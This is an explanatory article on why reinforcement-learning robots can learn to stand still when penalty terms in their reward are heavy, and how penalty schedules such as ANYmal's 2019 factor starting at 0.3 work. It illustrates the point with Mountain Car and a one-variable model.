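# Learned inaction under penalty terms, and schedules that raise penalty weights during training

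## Rewards built from task terms and penalty terms

Learned inaction occurs when reinforcement learning trains a robot or other machine to move little or not at all, although its task requires movement. It arises when the reward combines task terms, which reward doing the job, with penalty terms, which discourage things like energy use, jerky motion or unwanted contact. If the penalties outweigh the task reward an unskilled learner can get, standing still scores better than a clumsy attempt. Engineers often respond with a penalty schedule, which starts the penalty weights low and raises them during training. Work on the four-legged robot ANYmal in 2019, which started its penalties at 30 per cent of their full weight, made the practice prominent. The need for such schedules also raises the question of how well a weighted sum of separate aims expresses what a designer wants.

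### How a policy learns

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to make well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. One example is a four-legged robot with twelve motors, three per leg, learning to walk forward at 1 metre per second in a physics simulator. Fifty times a second, the controller reads the robot's joint angles, its tilt and the commanded speed, and sets a target angle for each joint.

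The robot's policy is the rule that turns those readings into actions. In current work, a neural network computes the policy, and learning changes the network's parameters. An episode is one attempt at the task. For the imagined robot, it lasts 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, unless something ends it sooner. The return is the total reward over an episode. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on basic concepts, defines the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

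Many algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps per second, a reward one second away counts for about 61 per cent of its full value, and a reward five seconds away for about 8 per cent.

If the policy always took the same action in a given situation, training would never find a better one. The algorithm therefore adds exploration noise, drawn at random from a bell curve, to the average action the network computes for each joint. This noise makes the robot's legs tremble, and if a tremble brings more reward, the next update moves the policy a little in that direction.

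Two algorithms dominate the work on legged robots, and both keep policy updates small. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which improves a local estimate of the return while limiting how far the new policy may differ from the old. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which gets a similar effect with less computation by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, for example 20 per cent, in one update.

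Small updates make training stable, but they also keep it close to the current policy, because both algorithms learn from the movements that this policy and its noise produce. A gait that never appears in the data has no influence on the next update. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, write that the two algorithms reliably find good policies, but that on harder tasks the initial policy may get no useful reward signal.

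A policy is a local optimum if no small change to it raises the return, and a global optimum if no other policy has a higher return. If the imagined robot is standing still, a slight twitch of one knee adds torque and smoothness penalties without moving the body forward. Walking requires several legs to push and swing in the right order, which a single twitch doesn't achieve. Standing can therefore be a local optimum even when walking would earn a much higher return.

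### The weighted sum

The usual reward for a legged robot is, as Ha and colleagues describe it, a linear combination of reward terms and penalty terms. With the penalties gathered behind one multiplier, it reads:

r = (w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + …) − k × (c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + …)

Each T is a task term, which rewards doing the job, and each P is a penalty term, which subtracts reward based on how the robot does it. The weights are w and c, and the penalty factor k scales all the penalties together. Most published reward tables omit k and write penalty weights as negative numbers, which is equivalent to setting k to 1. A penalty schedule starts with k below 1 and raises it during training, or raises individual penalty weights in the same way. Because a low k makes every policy score higher, a fair comparison uses the full-weight return, which is the policy's total reward computed with the final weights, whatever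 weights it trained on.

Such sums can be long. The reward in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) has 14 terms for a quadruped and 16 for a humanoid. A shorter list is enough for the imagined robot, and Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) give one with all its weights in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*. Their main task term adds 1.0 × exp(−e²/0.25) to the reward at each step, where e is the difference between commanded and actual speed in metres per second. A second task term, with a weight of 0.8, does the same for the rate of turning.

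If the imagined robot stands still when commanded to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, its speed error is 1 and the first term gives it exp(−4), about 0.02. The second term still gives it the full 0.8, because the command includes no turning and the robot isn't turning. A perfect walker receives 1.8 before penalties, about 0.98 more per step than the idle robot. If walking adds more than that in extra penalties, standing still gives a higher total reward. At a commanded speed of half a metre per second, the difference shrinks to about 0.63, because the smaller speed error raises the idle robot's first term to 0.37. Qian and colleagues' own policy did learn to walk, so their penalties were not large enough to prevent it.

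The penalties in this table also reduce the return from exploration noise. Two of them, each with a weight of 0.01, penalize abrupt changes between successive actions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on each of twelve joints, and each draw is independent, together they subtract an average of 0.96 per step from a motionless policy's reward, about as much as walking could add. Halving the standard deviation reduces the penalty to 0.24. Early in training, the policy can therefore raise its return simply by reducing the noise, but the robot then tries fewer new movements. Schulman and colleagues describe an optional bonus for randomness in PPO that can counteract this.

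### What the penalties protect

Designers keep the penalty terms because a robot trained without them tends to break, overheat or fail outside the simulator.

Torque penalties help keep motors from overheating. The main loss in the electric motors of legged robots grows with the square of the torque, and a common penalty, used for example in *FT-WBC* (2026), sums the squared torques over the joints. Doubling the torque at a joint therefore quadruples both its heating and its contribution to the penalty. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree Go2, a commercial quadruped, carry 5 kilograms at 1 metre per second. With an ordinary learned policy, the robot overheated after 19 minutes, with the battery far from empty. With a policy trained with a penalty on predicted motor temperatures, it walked for 174 minutes, until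 the battery ran out.

The sum of squared torques only approximates motor heating. A robot shuts down when its hottest motor crosses the temperature limit, so a gait with a low total can still overheat one motor. In Qian and colleagues' trial with a 3-kilogram load, overheating in the front-left knee motor alone stopped the comparison policy after about seven minutes. Energy penalties are used to reduce battery drain, and they often penalize mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by joint speed. That penalty is zero when the robot stands still, but the torque penalty is not, because the motors must hold the body up.

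Ségas and colleagues trained a comparison policy with an added squared-torque penalty at a weight of 0.0003. They report that this was the largest weight at which policies still learned to walk on all their terrains. This is evidence that the weight has an upper limit, but not specifically that exceeding it causes inaction, since a robot could cross flat ground well and still fail on the stairs. For their temperature penalty, they used a schedule with a single step, keeping the penalty off for the first 5,000 training iterations and applying it at full weight once the policies had mastered the terrains.

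Smoothness penalties reduce the reward when actions change rapidly or joint accelerations are high. This protects the motors and helps a policy transfer from simulation to a real machine. Physical motors have limited bandwidth, so they follow the policy's torque commands less accurately than simulated motors, which can deliver any torque profile. Ha and colleagues describe a standard simulated humanoid whose reward encourages forward motion without adequately accounting for smoothness. Its joints oscillate at high frequency between extremes as it glides forward, a motion that no hardware could reproduce.

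Contact penalties protect the robot's body and whatever is around it. The imagined robot's feet should touch the floor, but its knees should not. The penalty in *Bridging the Gap* (2026) counts contacts above a threshold on the wrong parts of the body. Other terms penalize hard landings, which can damage the gearbox in some leg designs. *FT-WBC* penalizes foot forces above a set limit, and Ha and colleagues mention impact penalties as the usual remedy for stomping. An unskilled walker stumbles, scrapes and stamps, so it accumulates these penalties much faster than a skilled one.

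### Falling, standing still, and two explanations

Training code commonly ends an episode before its time limit when the robot falls or its torso hits something. Early termination saves simulation time, but it stops the penalties as well as the task rewards. Suppose the imagined robot's first clumsy attempts at walking net −0.5 per time step. Ignoring the discount, stumbling on for a full episode gives a return of −500, while falling after 40 time steps gives −20, so the robot gets a higher return by falling.

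Designers counter this with a fixed penalty for ending early, such as the 10 in *MPC-Injection* (2026) or the 200 in Qian and colleagues' table, or with a bonus for every step the robot stays up, such as the 0.75 in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026). Neither makes the robot walk. A penalty of 200 lowers the return for ending early from −20 to −220, which is still better than −500, and standing still is better than both, with a return of roughly zero. A bonus of 0.75 per step adds 750 to the return over a full episode, whether the robot stands or walks.

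Some designers anticipate this problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a reward term for swinging the legs, added to prevent a policy that stays in place and collects the maximum reward for steady feet, absence of slip and smoothness. Inaction does maximize those three terms, but not necessarily the total reward, and most of the dispute over penalty schedules is about whether it does both.

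If the imagined robot ends its training motionless, one explanation is that a walking policy would earn a higher return with the penalties at full weight, but the learner never found it because every small change from standing still lowered the return. On this account, the reward is sound and the training process is at fault. Lower penalties early in training would let the robot learn to walk while mistakes reduced its return only slightly. By the time the penalties reached full weight, it would walk well enough to earn more than it would by standing still.

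The other explanation is that inaction is the best policy under the stated weights, and the robot has found it. In that case, the weights do not express what the designer wanted, and a schedule cannot raise the best return attainable at full weight. At most, it can produce a walking policy that scores worse than standing and that the learner has not yet abandoned. Which explanation applies depends on how the penalty weight compares with the break-even weight, above which inaction outscores every active policy, and the collapse weight, above which no active policy is even a local optimum.

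Showing that the search failed takes much less evidence than showing that inaction is best. A single walking policy that earns a higher return than standing still, with penalties at full weight, is enough to show the former, and a schedule is one way to produce such a policy. Showing that inaction is best requires ruling out every active policy, including those nobody has found. No one can test them all for a real robot with twelve motors, and a hundred training runs that all ended in standing still would be compatible with either explanation.

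## A small example: when doing nothing is a trap and when it is the best policy

### Continuous Mountain Car

In Continuous Mountain Car, a toy driving task, a learner can end up motionless even though a much better policy exists. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so it must rock back and forth between the two slopes until it has enough momentum. Andrew Moore introduced the problem in his 1990 doctoral thesis, and researchers still use it as a quick test of learning algorithms.

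The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a documentation page for the Gymnasium library of test tasks, gives the current rules. At every step, the policy picks a force between −1 and 1, and the reward is −0.1 times the square of that force. Reaching the hilltop adds 100. An episode ends at the hilltop or after 999 steps. Full force changes the car's speed by 0.0015 per step, but gravity on the steepest stretch changes it by 0.0025, so constantly pushing right carries the car only partway up.

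An idle car scores 0. Uniformly random forces have an average square of one third, so an episode of them that never reaches the top scores about −33 (−0.1 × 1/3 × 999). The task's original page, the Gym wiki's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, defined solving the task as a return above 90. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) reports an average of 93.48 over 1,000 episodes for a policy trained with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. That policy received the 100 for reaching the top and lost about 6.5 to the force penalty.

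No successful policy can score below inaction here. Full force at all 999 steps would incur a penalty of 99.9, which still leaves 0.1 if the car arrives on the last step. Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing MountainCarContinuous-v0*, a model page with self-reported results, lists a return of 94.57 for a tuned PPO policy, which implies about 5.4 points of penalties. The penalty weight would have to rise about eighteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.8, before that policy scored no better than inaction. The break-even weight is at least 1.8, because it would be higher for a successful policy that used less force.

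These sums leave out the discount factor, which can change the ranking. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a car that uses full force throughout and arrives after more than about 240 steps has a lower discounted return than an idle car, because the reward of 100 is worth only about 9 by then. The tuned PPO policy used a discount of 0.9999, which preserves 90 per cent of the reward even at the end of the episode.

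### Why a learner stops before it finds the hilltop

Until the car first reaches the top, the reward of 100 has no effect on training. All the learner's data come from failed episodes, and those with less force score higher. Halving the range of the random forces cuts the penalty from 33 to about 8, but it also makes the car less likely to discover the rocking motion that would reach the goal. The Gym wiki warned that if an agent doesn't reach the target soon enough, it learns not to move and then never finds the target.

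In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often this happens. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate the long-term value of each action and a second to choose actions with high estimates. They ran 1,000 trials of each method and recorded when the car first reached the goal. DDPG got there within 50,000 steps in 22 per cent of trials with noise added to its actions, and in 42 per cent with noise added to the network's parameters instead.

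Their comparison method did not use the reward while exploring. It tried random policies, recorded where each one took the car and how much energy it used, and varied those policies to reach new outcomes. It found the hilltop after about 3,800 steps on average, often during the opening phase, when the policies were still essentially random. Colas and colleagues described the reward before the first success as deceptive, and concluded that the task is simple for an algorithm that is not misled by it.

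The two methods also differ in how they explore, though. The reward-blind search keeps one policy for a whole episode, while DDPG with action noise perturbs the car's force from step to step. A consistent policy may be better at building momentum whatever the penalty. Training DDPG with the force penalty set to zero would help separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the exploration method.

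The 22 per cent figure can't be put down to the penalty alone, because DDPG also seems to have problems of its own. When Colas and colleagues filled its memory with episodes from the reward-blind search, it did only slightly better on Mountain Car, and still worse than that search alone. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, later showed that DDPG can get stuck at a poor solution even in a very simple control problem, and traced this to the combination of rare rewards and a deterministic environment.

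Newer algorithms can fall into the same trap. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, tested soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. Even so, the policy left the car still, which avoided the penalty for using force. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to success after about 80,000 steps. In a third version, a language model wrote a simple rule for rocking the car, and the program added the rule's output to the policy's actions between steps 50,000 and 53,000. The return rose at once, and the policy kept rocking the car after the guidance ended.

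The help in that last version briefly changed the car's actions but not the reward. The resulting policy kept scoring well under the ordinary reward, which is direct evidence that SAC ended up idle because it failed to find a better policy. The tuned PPO policy is further evidence, since it learned the task in 20,000 steps with the penalty at full weight. Its settings included exploration noise that depends on the car's state. Whether a learner gets stuck doing nothing under this reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the reward.

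A penalty schedule may not help the learners that fail. A lower weight weakens the incentive to stop, but it creates no incentive to approach the hill, since the task term is zero everywhere short of the top. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes an extreme case, a grid task called deep sea, in which moving left carries no penalty and moving right carries a penalty of 0.01 divided by the width of the grid. The penalties for crossing the whole grid total only 0.01, yet avoiding them leads a learner away from the best policy.

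Some training code rescales rewards by how much they have recently varied, which makes a low penalty weight even less useful. If the penalty is the only reward a learner has received, rescaling magnifies it again, however small its weight. The settings on the Hugging Face page turn rescaling off. A schedule can help more when partial success earns some reward, as it does for a walking robot whose task term rises gradually with its speed.

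### A one-variable model

A model with a single variable makes it possible to work out exactly what a schedule does in that more favourable case. The model is an original illustration, with simple formulas and no robot data behind it. Let x be the amount of movement, for example the size of a robot's stride, with x = 0 for standing still. The task term is 4x³/(1 + x³), and the penalty is x² multiplied by a weight w. The score is then:

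V(x) = 4x³/(1 + x³) − w·x²

The task term rises very slowly at first, because a slight movement achieves almost nothing, and levels off near 4. It is 0.004 for a movement of 0.1, 2 for a movement of 1, and about 3.56 for a movement of 2. The penalty grows from the start. At w = 1, the penalty for a movement of 0.1 is 0.01, more than twice the task term.

The learner in this model makes small changes to x, always in the direction that raises the score. The slope of the score determines that direction:

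V′(x) = 2x × [6x/(1 + x³)² − w]

Movement increases when the fraction inside the brackets is larger than w, and decreases when it is smaller. The fraction is zero at x = 0, rises to a peak, and then falls, so for moderate weights it equals w at two values of x. A learner that starts below the lower value returns to zero. One that starts above it moves to the upper value and settles there, because further movement would add more penalty than reward.

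At w = 1, the barrier is at about 0.17 and the upper value is at about 1.19. A learner just above the barrier scores below zero until its movement reaches about 0.25, but each small increase in movement improves its score. A learner that starts at x = 0.1 is below the barrier, so it reduces its movement until it stands still, even though moving at 1.19 would score 1.09 more.

At w = 0.3, the barrier drops to about 0.05, and the same learner, starting from the same place, climbs to about 1.69. If the weight then rises gradually to 1, the learner moves less as the penalty grows and settles at 1.19. This is the best policy for w = 1, which the learner could not reach by training at w = 1 from the start.

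Near zero, the barrier is close to w/6, so a learner at x = 0.1 needs a starting weight below about 0.6 to climb. The weight also has to stay low until the learner has passed the barrier that the higher weight will create. If w jumps from 0.3 to 1 before x passes 0.17, the learner slides back to zero.

The training score can mislead here because the penalty weight changes during training, so policies need to be compared by their returns at full weight. At w = 0.3, the learner's movement is 1.69 and it scores 2.46. Its training score then falls throughout the rise in weight, reaching 1.09 at w = 1. But its policy has improved, since a movement of 1.69 would score only 0.46 at full weight.

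### The break-even weight and the collapse weight

A moving policy beats inaction when its score is above zero. Dividing the score by x² turns that condition into 4x/(1 + x³) > w. The left side is largest where 2x³ = 1, at x ≈ 0.79, and its value there, about 2.12, is the model's break-even weight.

At an active local optimum, the slope of the score is zero, which requires 6x/(1 + x³)² = w. The collapse weight is therefore the maximum of the left side, about 2.44, which occurs when 5x³ = 1 (x ≈ 0.58). As w approaches this value from below, the barrier moves to larger x and the settling point to smaller x until they meet. Above it, less movement always scores higher, so a learner drifts to zero from any starting point.

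| Final weight w | Barrier | Where a moving learner settles | Its score (inaction scores 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.69 | 2.46 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 2.3 | 0.46 | 0.72 | −0.105 |
| 2.5 | none | nowhere but 0 | 0, once it has stopped |

A schedule can find the better policy if the final penalty weight is below 2.12. A learner that starts at 0.1 needs a schedule only when that weight is above about 0.6, because below that it reaches the better policy without one. Between those two weights, inaction is a trap because a better policy exists that the learner can reach if the penalty is temporarily reduced, but not by making small changes from standing still.

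When w is between 2.12 and 2.44, a schedule preserves a policy that scores worse than inaction. At w = 2.3, a learner that has already been moving stays at about 0.72, because every small change from there lowers its score. It scores about −0.105, while a learner trained at 2.3 from the start stops moving and scores 0. The designer may well have wanted the robot that moves, but by the stated reward the schedule has produced the worse result. The moving policy is the local optimum here, so it would be wrong to say that the schedule helped the learner escape one.

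If the final penalty weight is above 2.44, a schedule only delays the collapse, though the delay can be long enough to hide it. At w = 2.5, the slope is −2 at x = 1 but only −0.07 at x = 0.58, just past the point where the last active optimum disappeared. A learner at x = 0.58 therefore reduces its movement about 27 times more slowly than one at x = 1. An engineer who stops training soon after the weight reaches its final value could find the robot still moving and conclude that the schedule had worked.

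A robot that moves at the end of training could therefore be in any of the three regimes. If its return at the full penalty weight is higher than the return for standing still, it is in the first regime, and the schedule found something better than inaction. If its return is lower, more training at the final weight shows whether the policy holds or decays. A comparison on 17 simulated tasks, described below, provides related measurements. If the reward ranks inaction above the wanted behaviour, the problem lies in the objective, and more training won't resolve it.

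### The same final weight with different results

In the model, the final policy depends on the earlier weights as well as the final one. At any final weight below 2.44, a learner can end at zero or at the upper value, depending on which side of the barrier its earlier training left it on. Two robots trained with identical final rewards can therefore behave quite differently.

A collapse is also hard to reverse. Suppose the weight rises to 2.5 and the learner collapses until only a residual movement of 0.01 remains. Returning the weight to 2.3, or even to 1, doesn't bring the movement back. The barrier must first fall below 0.01, which takes a weight under about 0.06, even though a skilled learner could have tolerated a weight of 1. Lowering the penalties after a robot has stopped is therefore a poor substitute for keeping them low at the start.

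### What the model leaves out

Whether inaction is a trap depends on the shape of the task term. If the term were 4x/(1 + x), which rewards small movements roughly in proportion to their size, its slope at zero would be 4, while the penalty's slope would be 0. A small enough movement would then increase the total reward at any penalty weight, so inaction would never be a local optimum. The trap appears in the model because the cubic term gives small movements almost no reward. This is plausible for a legged robot, which needs several joints to work together before it gets anywhere, but designers can shrink or remove the trap by rewarding partial progress.

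The example also leaves out exploration noise, which can help or hurt. Suppose the actual movement scatters around x with a standard deviation of σ, and backward movement loses what the same forward movement would earn. For small movements, the average slope becomes roughly 12(x² + σ²) − 2wx. Once σ is larger than about w/12, or 0.08 at w = 1, this slope is positive at every small x, and the barrier disappears because occasional large movements earn enough to raise the average. With enough noise, the learner that got stuck at 0.1 would learn to move more without any schedule.

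*Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) supports this picture with experiments in a small grid world with two locally optimal policies. The learner was given the exact gradient of its return, which ruled out sampling errors as a cause of difficulty. Optimization was still difficult because of the shape of the objective. Rewarding randomness changed that shape and led to better solutions overall.

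But penalties also act on the noise. A learner near zero gains by reducing the noise, as with the imagined robot's smoothness penalties, and that brings the barrier back. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) works through the simplest version of this, a single action a drawn from a bell curve, with a reward of −a². The best policy has a mean of zero and no noise, but a bonus for randomness with a weight of 0.5 keeps the standard deviation at 0.5. Noise can also undo a policy that a schedule has only just preserved. At w = 2.3, the moving learner's score of −0.105 is only 0.027 above the score at the barrier, so a run of unlucky updates could carry the learner across the barrier and down to zero.

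This example has a single parameter, x, but the network controlling a robot with twelve motors has thousands. More dimensions may offer routes around a barrier, but they also make those routes harder to find by chance, because most random changes waste energy and few move the body. The break-even weight can be calculated here in two lines of algebra, but it stays unknown for a real robot because a successful policy gives only a lower bound on it, as in Mountain Car.

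The model also has no early termination. If its score were the reward at each step, the moving policy at w = 2.3 would lose about 105 over a 1,000-step episode. When a fall ends the episode, it also ends these losses, so a schedule that keeps a skilled robot moving after the penalty weight passes break-even gives it the same incentive to fall that an unskilled robot has.

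## ANYmal in 2019: penalty weights that start at 30 per cent

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains the standard example of a penalty schedule in legged robotics. The robot, ANYmal, is dog-sized, weighs about 32 kilograms and has three motorized joints in each of its four legs. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained one policy to follow speed commands, another to run as fast as possible, and a third to get the robot upright after a fall. They trained all three in simulation with TRPO, then ran them on the physical robot.

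### Unnatural motion or no motion

Hwangbo and colleagues found that when penalties for joint torque and joint speed were low, a simulated robot learned unnatural motions that they doubted would work on a physical machine. When the penalties were high, it learned to stand still. They explained that standing is "already a good local minimum" when motion carries a high penalty. They wrote the objective as a function to minimize, so their minimum corresponds to an optimum in the one-variable model.

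That description fits both explanations of inaction, though their remedy makes most sense if a better walking policy exists.

ANYmal's policy also started close to standing. It sets a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller turns the difference between the target and actual angles into torque, so even an untrained policy roughly holds the robot up. Hwangbo and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an untrained policy that sets torques directly produces many falls. In the one-variable model, however, starting near standing corresponds to starting with x near zero, on the side of the barrier that leads back to inaction.

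They therefore multiplied the penalties by a factor that starts at 0.3 and rises towards 1, so that the robot would learn to perform its task first and to respect the constraints later. They relate this to curriculum learning, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009 and in which a learner gets progressively harder examples. The ANYmal version changes the objective instead of the examples.

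Curricula for walking predate the ANYmal work. In *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018), a virtual assistant applies supporting forces to the learner's body and withdraws them as the learner improves. Later researchers adopted the ANYmal idea of reducing the penalties early in training. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) cites the ANYmal work as the example of a curriculum applied to rewards, and the penalty factor in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explicitly follows it.

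### Which terms the factor scales

The reward for walking has eight terms, and the reward for recovering from a fall has eleven. The weights below apply per second of simulated time. "Exempt" marks the terms that the penalty factor k does not multiply.

| Quantity | Walking | Recovery from a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Match to commanded forward and sideways speed | 10, exempt | – |
| Match to commanded turning rate | 6, exempt | – |
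| Tilt of the body | 0.4 | 6 (squared), exempt |
| Joint torque, squared | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Joint speed, squared | 0.03 | 0.2, only above 8 radians per second |
| Joint acceleration, squared | – | 0.0000005 |
| Change in torque between steps, squared | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Swinging feet above or below 7 cm (squared distance × foot speed) | 0.1 | – |
| Slipping at points of contact | 2, feet only | 6, all contacts (squared speed) |
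| Impacts on parts other than the feet | – | 6 |
| Number of places where the robot touches itself | – | 6 |
| Hips and knees close to a folded pose | – | 6, 7 and 7 |

Body tilt appears in both columns, but k scales it only for walking. When the robot has to get up, being upright is the objective, so that term keeps its full weight throughout. k also scales the rewards in the last row, which are for bringing the joints close to a folded pose once the body is within about 45 degrees of upright. So Hwangbo and colleagues separated the objective from everything else, which differs slightly from separating task rewards from penalties.

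The contact terms differ because a walking robot starts on its feet and a fallen robot starts with its body on the ground. If a walking robot's body hits the ground, the episode ends and the robot receives a one-off penalty of 1. A fallen robot has to push against the ground to get up, so its policy instead receives penalties for sliding contacts, for impacts on parts other than the feet, and for contacts between its own limbs and body. With k at 0.3, a robot that thrashes about on the floor receives only 30 per cent of the full penalty for each of these contacts.

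Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that tuning the costs and starting conditions for walking takes about two days. The recovery policy took about a week, partly because the person training it had never worked with a real robot. Getting the robot to stand up was no harder than the other tasks, but making the motion safe took several revisions of the cost function. They found high impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts unintuitive to express as costs. A schedule doesn't help with that, because it only changes when the penalties apply.

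### The update rule

After each training iteration, the rule replaces k with k^0.997. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 makes it slightly larger but never takes it past 1. Starting from 0.3, the factor after j iterations is:

k = 0.3^(0.997^j)

The first update raises k only to about 0.301. It reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.50 after 184, 0.76 after 500, 0.90 after 811 and 0.94 after 1,000. k grows fastest at about iteration 62, when it is near 0.37, and more slowly after that. Most of the increase comes in the first few hundred iterations, whether or not the robot can walk by then, because the schedule depends only on the iteration count. Later schedules in other work tie the increase to performance.

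The starting value of k should be low enough to prevent the robot's initial tendency to stand still, and Hwangbo and colleagues write that a designer can easily tune it by watching the first hundred iterations. During those iterations k rises only from 0.30 to 0.41, so the designer can see whether the robot starts to move but not whether it will keep moving when k is twice as high.

They chose the exponent so that k would be close to 1, at about 0.9, by the end of training. This requires estimating how many iterations training will take, and they refer designers to published experience for that estimate. They used a starting value of 0.3 and an exponent of 0.997 in every training session. They suspected that many other rules that rise steadily towards 1 would work about as well, but did not report testing any.

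Because k never quite reaches 1, the policy never trains with the exact weights in the table. If training stops with k at 0.9, the policy has adapted to weights 10 per cent lower than those. This small difference could matter if the full weights were close to the collapse weight.

Training stopped when average performance had not improved by more than a set threshold in 300 iterations. If that average was calculated with the current penalty weights, their rise would have held it down even as the gait improved, as happens to the training score in the one-variable model.

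The factor k also scaled the disturbances in the simulation. Early in training, the policy therefore faced weaker disturbances as well as lower penalties, so a successful run doesn't show which of the two mattered.

### A clumsy gait and a polished one

The published weights make it possible to illustrate how the schedule could work. The reward for matching the commanded speed, per second, is:

10 / (exp(4d) + 2 + exp(−4d))

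Here d is the gap between the commanded and actual speed in metres per second. A robot that exactly matches the command receives a reward of 2.5 per second. If the command is 1 metre per second and the robot stands still, it receives 0.18, so walking at the commanded speed adds about 2.3 per second.

The joint-speed penalty is 0.03 times the sum of the squared joint speeds. As an illustration, suppose two gaits both match the command, but the clumsy one moves all twelve joints at 3 radians per second (about half a turn per second) and the polished one moves them at 2.

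| Gait | Penalty at k = 0.3 | Advantage over standing | Penalty at k = 1 | Advantage over standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy, 3 radians per second | 0.97 | +1.35 | 3.24 | −0.92 |
| Polished, 2 radians per second | 0.43 | +1.89 | 1.44 | +0.88 |

With the full penalty from the start, a robot with a clumsy gait would earn more reward by standing still, but at 30 per cent it earns more by walking, and it can then improve by moving its joints less. If the gait stays as clumsy, it earns less than standing once k passes about 0.72, at roughly iteration 430. For walking to still earn more when k reaches 1, the robot must have reduced its joint speeds to about 2.5 radians per second or less. At k = 0.3, the limit is 4.6.

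If ANYmal's full reward behaved like this, standing would be a local optimum that a schedule could help training avoid, because the polished gait earns more reward than standing at full penalty weight.

Robots early in training do worse than the clumsy walker, though, because they don't match the command. A robot that moves its joints at 3 radians per second but travels at only half a metre per second earns 0.87 more than standing before the penalty. At k = 0.3 the penalty is 0.97, so standing still scores slightly higher. Such a robot would need a lower starting factor, slower joints or lucky exploration.

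The tracking reward adds to the difficulty because it is nearly flat close to standing, like the cubic task term in the one-variable model. Under a command of 1 metre per second, going from standing to 0.1 metres per second adds only 0.08 to the reward, while going from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.38. Hwangbo and colleagues chose a bounded curve to keep a robot with large errors from learning to fall and end the episode.

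The mixture of commands may make walking easier to learn. During training, the commanded forward speed varied at random between −1 and 1 metre per second. Under a command of 0.25, the first 0.1 metres per second of speed adds 0.32, about four times as much as under a command of 1. A robot could learn its first steps from slow commands and then extend them to faster ones. But slow commands also reduce what the robot loses by standing still. Averaged over the whole range of forward commands, and ignoring sideways motion and turning, perfect tracking gains only about 1.3 over standing.

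### Torque, and errors in the printed formulas

The illustration leaves out every penalty except joint speed, and torque is the most serious omission. On the physical robot, the trained walking policy used an average torque of 8.23 newton-metres. If that is an average over the individual joints, the torque penalty at full weight is at least 4.1 per second (0.005 × 12 × 8.23²), which is more than the robot gains in tracking reward by walking. A standing robot also incurs part of this penalty, so only the difference between standing and walking matters. Hwangbo and colleagues don't report the torque for standing still, so the size of that difference is unknown.

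These figures are also hard to reconcile with the robot staying on its feet. A perfect walker would gain 4 per second from the two tracking terms but lose 4.1 to the torque penalty and 1.4 to the joint-speed penalty, for a total of about −1.5 per second. It would do better to fall immediately and take a one-off penalty of 1. Either the average torque means something other than what this calculation assumes, or the printed weights do not exactly match the reward used in training.

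The preprint's supplement has other apparent errors. It defines the tracking curve as negative and then gives it a negative weight, which makes good tracking a cost. The recovery terms use the same curve with positive weights, which gives the sensible result.

The formula for forward speed also includes the simulation's time step inside the curve, which shrinks the speed error. The reported discount factor and its half-life of 5.77 seconds imply a step of 0.01 seconds. At that step, the formula taken literally would make matching a command of 1 metre per second worth only 0.001 more than standing still, so the robot would have almost no reason to walk.

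*Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter, 2019), a companion paper on the same robot, defines the curve without a time step. The illustration uses that definition and treats good tracking as a reward. Anyone reusing the weights should first check them against the version published in *Science Robotics*.

### Results on the robot

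The physical ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25 per cent faster than its previous record of 1.2. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the newer ANYmal D reaches up to 2.5 metres per second on rough terrain, after training with a curriculum that favours the tasks on which the learner is improving fastest.

Hwangbo and colleagues also compared their command-following policy with the best existing controller for ANYmal, which engineers had designed using a model of the robot. Given the same random commands for 30 seconds, the learned policy had an average speed error of 0.143 metres per second, against 0.231 for the older controller. It also used less torque (8.23 newton-metres against 11.7) and less mechanical power (78.1 watts against 97.3). The researchers attribute the torque saving to straighter knees, a posture that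 would have made the older controller fall much more often. After they relaxed the constraints on joint speed, the recovery policy righted the robot from all nine starting positions they tried.

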